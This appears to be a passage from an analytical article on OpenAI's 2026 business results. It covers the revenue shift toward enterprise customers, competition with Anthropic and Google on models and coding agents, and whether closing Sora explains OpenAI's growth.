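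The shift in OpenAI's revenue from consumers to businesses is clearer. At the start of the year, consumers provided about 60 per cent of revenue and businesses 40 per cent, according to Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer. The Financial Times still put the business share at about 40 per cent in June. On 14 August Friar told shareholders that most revenue now came from businesses, according to a CNBC report relayed by IT之家 in *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). She had expected the two to be equal only at the end of the year. In November she described an even split and said that business revenue had doubled from one quarter to the next, while consumer revenue had risen by 20 per cent (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*).

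Friar's figures are consistent with the $6.7 billion that the Journal had reported for the second quarter. An even split of $10 billion is $5 billion each from businesses and consumers. Second-quarter revenue would then have been $2.5 billion from businesses and about $4.2 billion from consumers. Businesses therefore supplied about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase, or three-quarters of it, which is the result Simo had asked for in March.

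OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, although it shrank in relation to revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, but a profit of 15 per cent of revenue after it excluded pay in shares and charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Investors also still valued Anthropic more highly. It was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November, while OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

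### Business customers after the spring

OpenAI looks weaker on Ramp's index than on revenue. In January, 35.9 per cent of the companies using Ramp paid OpenAI, 19.5 per cent paid Anthropic and 4.5 per cent paid Google, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. By April Anthropic was 2.1 percentage points ahead of OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that Anthropic reached 43.8 per cent in August and extended its lead. Anthropic gained only about a third of a point that month, so OpenAI must have gained less than that or lost share.

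Part of the rise since April may come from a change in method. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes new ways of tracking payments to each supplier and a sample of more than 70,000 businesses, up from just over 50,000 in May. But the direction of change within August does not depend on a comparison with the spring.

OpenAI's business revenue grew by 32 per cent in July, a month before Ramp recorded the wider gap. Both can be right, because a company that already paid for ChatGPT would add to OpenAI's revenue by running agents all day without changing Ramp's count of customers. The growth may also have come from large or foreign companies that don't use Ramp. Friar attributed the increase in revenue to coding and cybersecurity products and to Dots, OpenAI's platform for running agents inside companies. She also said that sales to small and medium-sized businesses had grown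 more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. That is harder to reconcile with Ramp's figures, unless most of the growth came in September or from existing customers.

### The models and the coding agents

OpenAI's best public model was about as capable as Anthropic's by the end of the year. In November Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

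This was not much of a change from February, when GPT-5.3 Codex matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a general index of ability and beat it by more than 10 per cent on the main coding benchmarks, according to 虎嗅. So OpenAI had already caught up on such tests before it closed Sora, but it was behind in the product built around the model. In 2025 Codex worked poorly on Windows and lacked basic conveniences that Claude Code had, and developers trusted Claude more with large projects.

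OpenAI fixed much of this over the spring. It released the desktop app in February, and an April update let Codex operate other programs on a computer. 虎嗅 observed in August that the two companies had expanded in opposite directions. Anthropic started with a tool for programmers and built other agents, such as Cowork, around it, while OpenAI put its coding agent inside a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already used. OpenAI's approach brings in users faster, but Anthropic seems to have earned more per user. Claude Code alone had annualised revenue of $14 billion in June, compared with just over $40 billion for all of OpenAI's products by the end of July.

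Google competed mainly on price. When Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 4 Neon as a coding agent, it scored in line with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at about half the cost per task. Such tests do not measure a company's reputation with developers or the controls it gives businesses over their agents, which 虎嗅 considered Anthropic's remaining strengths in June.

### What OpenAI gave up in video

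Google and xAI continued with video after OpenAI left. OpenAI seems to have lost little money by leaving. Purchases in the Sora app probably never reached $1 million in a month, while by the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI was taking in about $3.3 billion a month. Even counting subscriptions and API sales, video revenue would have had to grow enormously to matter next to revenue from agents.

The AI video market might have grown, but Utopai's high valuation in the autumn reflects what investors expect from AI video, not what studios pay for it now. Google also had less need for a quick return, because it could fund video from its other businesses and had YouTube, where people could show the results. Google's experience would therefore be weak evidence of whether OpenAI should have stayed in video, since OpenAI was short of chips and had no audience for video after Sora's decline.

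OpenAI kept its research on video models as a route to robotics, but gave up the product that might have helped pay for ever larger ones. Whether this was a mistake depends on how much a robot learns from a model trained to produce convincing clips, compared with a model trained directly on robots' movements or a general language model. Answering that would require comparing robots that differ only in this part of their training, rather than looking at Google's video subscription sales.

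### How far the cuts explain the gains

Sora's chips can account for only a small part of OpenAI's growth. If Sora's computing cost $1 million a day, closing it freed about $92 million worth over a quarter. If OpenAI earned its late-2025 average of $1.50 for each dollar spent on inference, the chips would have brought in about $140 million, or 4 per cent of the third quarter's increase in revenue. If Sora cost $15 million a day, which is much less plausible, the chips could account for over 60 per cent of the increase.

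The lower calculation leaves out the new video model that OpenAI decided not to train, which might have used many more chips than the app. It may also understate what the chips could earn, because OpenAI had customers waiting. In the 48 hours after GPT-5.6 and the merged app came out on 9 July, traffic reached about twice its previous peak. 董 reports that OpenAI gave each subscriber about 10 per cent more capacity by making inference more efficient, and that Altman warned of service interruptions.

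But OpenAI was adding resources on a much larger scale. Its adjusted costs (revenue plus adjusted operating loss) rose from $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the third. That $4.1 billion increase is about 45 times what Sora would have cost in a quarter at the lower estimate. Some of it went on staff and sales, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much went on chips. Still, the new spending could have affected the results far more than the money saved on Sora.

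Codex's growth also began too early for the cuts to have started it. By OpenAI's figures, the number of Codex users multiplied by about two and a half in the six weeks between the desktop app's release in February and the middle of March, before OpenAI had closed anything. It took another eleven weeks, until 2 June, to multiply by two and a half again. Growth did not visibly accelerate until July, when OpenAI released a new model, a new agent and the merged app on the same day. The earlier slowdown does not show that the cuts did harm, because growth rates usually fall as a product gets bigger. Altman said that use of the agents rose two and a half times within a week of the July releases. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that increase came from the better model and how much from putting Codex in front of ChatGPT's users.

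Demand was rising across the industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. One possible explanation it gave was that coding agents had become good enough around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as ChatGPT had turned a niche technology into a mass product. A company selling a competent coding agent in 2026 would have grown quickly whether or not it also ran a video app.

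Bloomberg credited OpenAI's recovery to competitive models, "aggressive price cuts" and its work on agents. Hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by half. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic was also paying heavily for chips on short contracts. OpenAI thus caught up in growth partly because Anthropic was earning less for the same work while its costs were rising.

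Friar also attributed OpenAI's earlier weakness to its contract with Microsoft, which she said had kept it from selling widely through other cloud companies. She said Anthropic had shown her how powerful such sales could be. OpenAI expected to benefit from them in 2027. If she is right, part of Anthropic's lead came from where customers could buy Claude, and closing Sora could not have reduced that part.

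A defender of the strategy can answer that chips are the wrong measure, because the consolidation was meant to end duplicated work and rivalry between teams. Simo's argument was also mostly about attention, not chips. Less than two months after the May reorganisation, OpenAI released an agent that office workers could use, and business revenue then doubled in a single quarter. The benefits of reorganising would take a quarter or two to appear, which fits a weak spring and a strong summer.

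This is a better argument for combining ChatGPT and Codex than for closing Sora. OpenAI could have merged the two, released GPT-5.6 and lowered its prices while still running a small paid video service. The Sora team had worked apart from the main research group, so closing it freed fewer of the people who were building agents than one might expect. Most of the other projects OpenAI dropped were small. The simplest reading of the numbers is that OpenAI gained because its agents were better and customers wanted them, that the merger made those agents easier to find, and that the cancellations helped somewhat when every chip was in use.

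Measuring the effect of the cuts properly would require comparing OpenAI with a version of itself that had the same models, prices and new chips but kept its side projects. The closest real comparison is Google, which kept making video and still released new models quickly, but it is much richer and has its own ways of reaching customers. OpenAI could make a better estimate from its own records, because it knows when it moved each group of chips and engineers, which customers it had been turning away or slowing down before the move, and what those customers spent afterwards. It could also compare existing ChatGPT subscribers who got Work on 9 July with similar ones who had to wait a few days, which would help separate the effect of the new agent from that of the new model.
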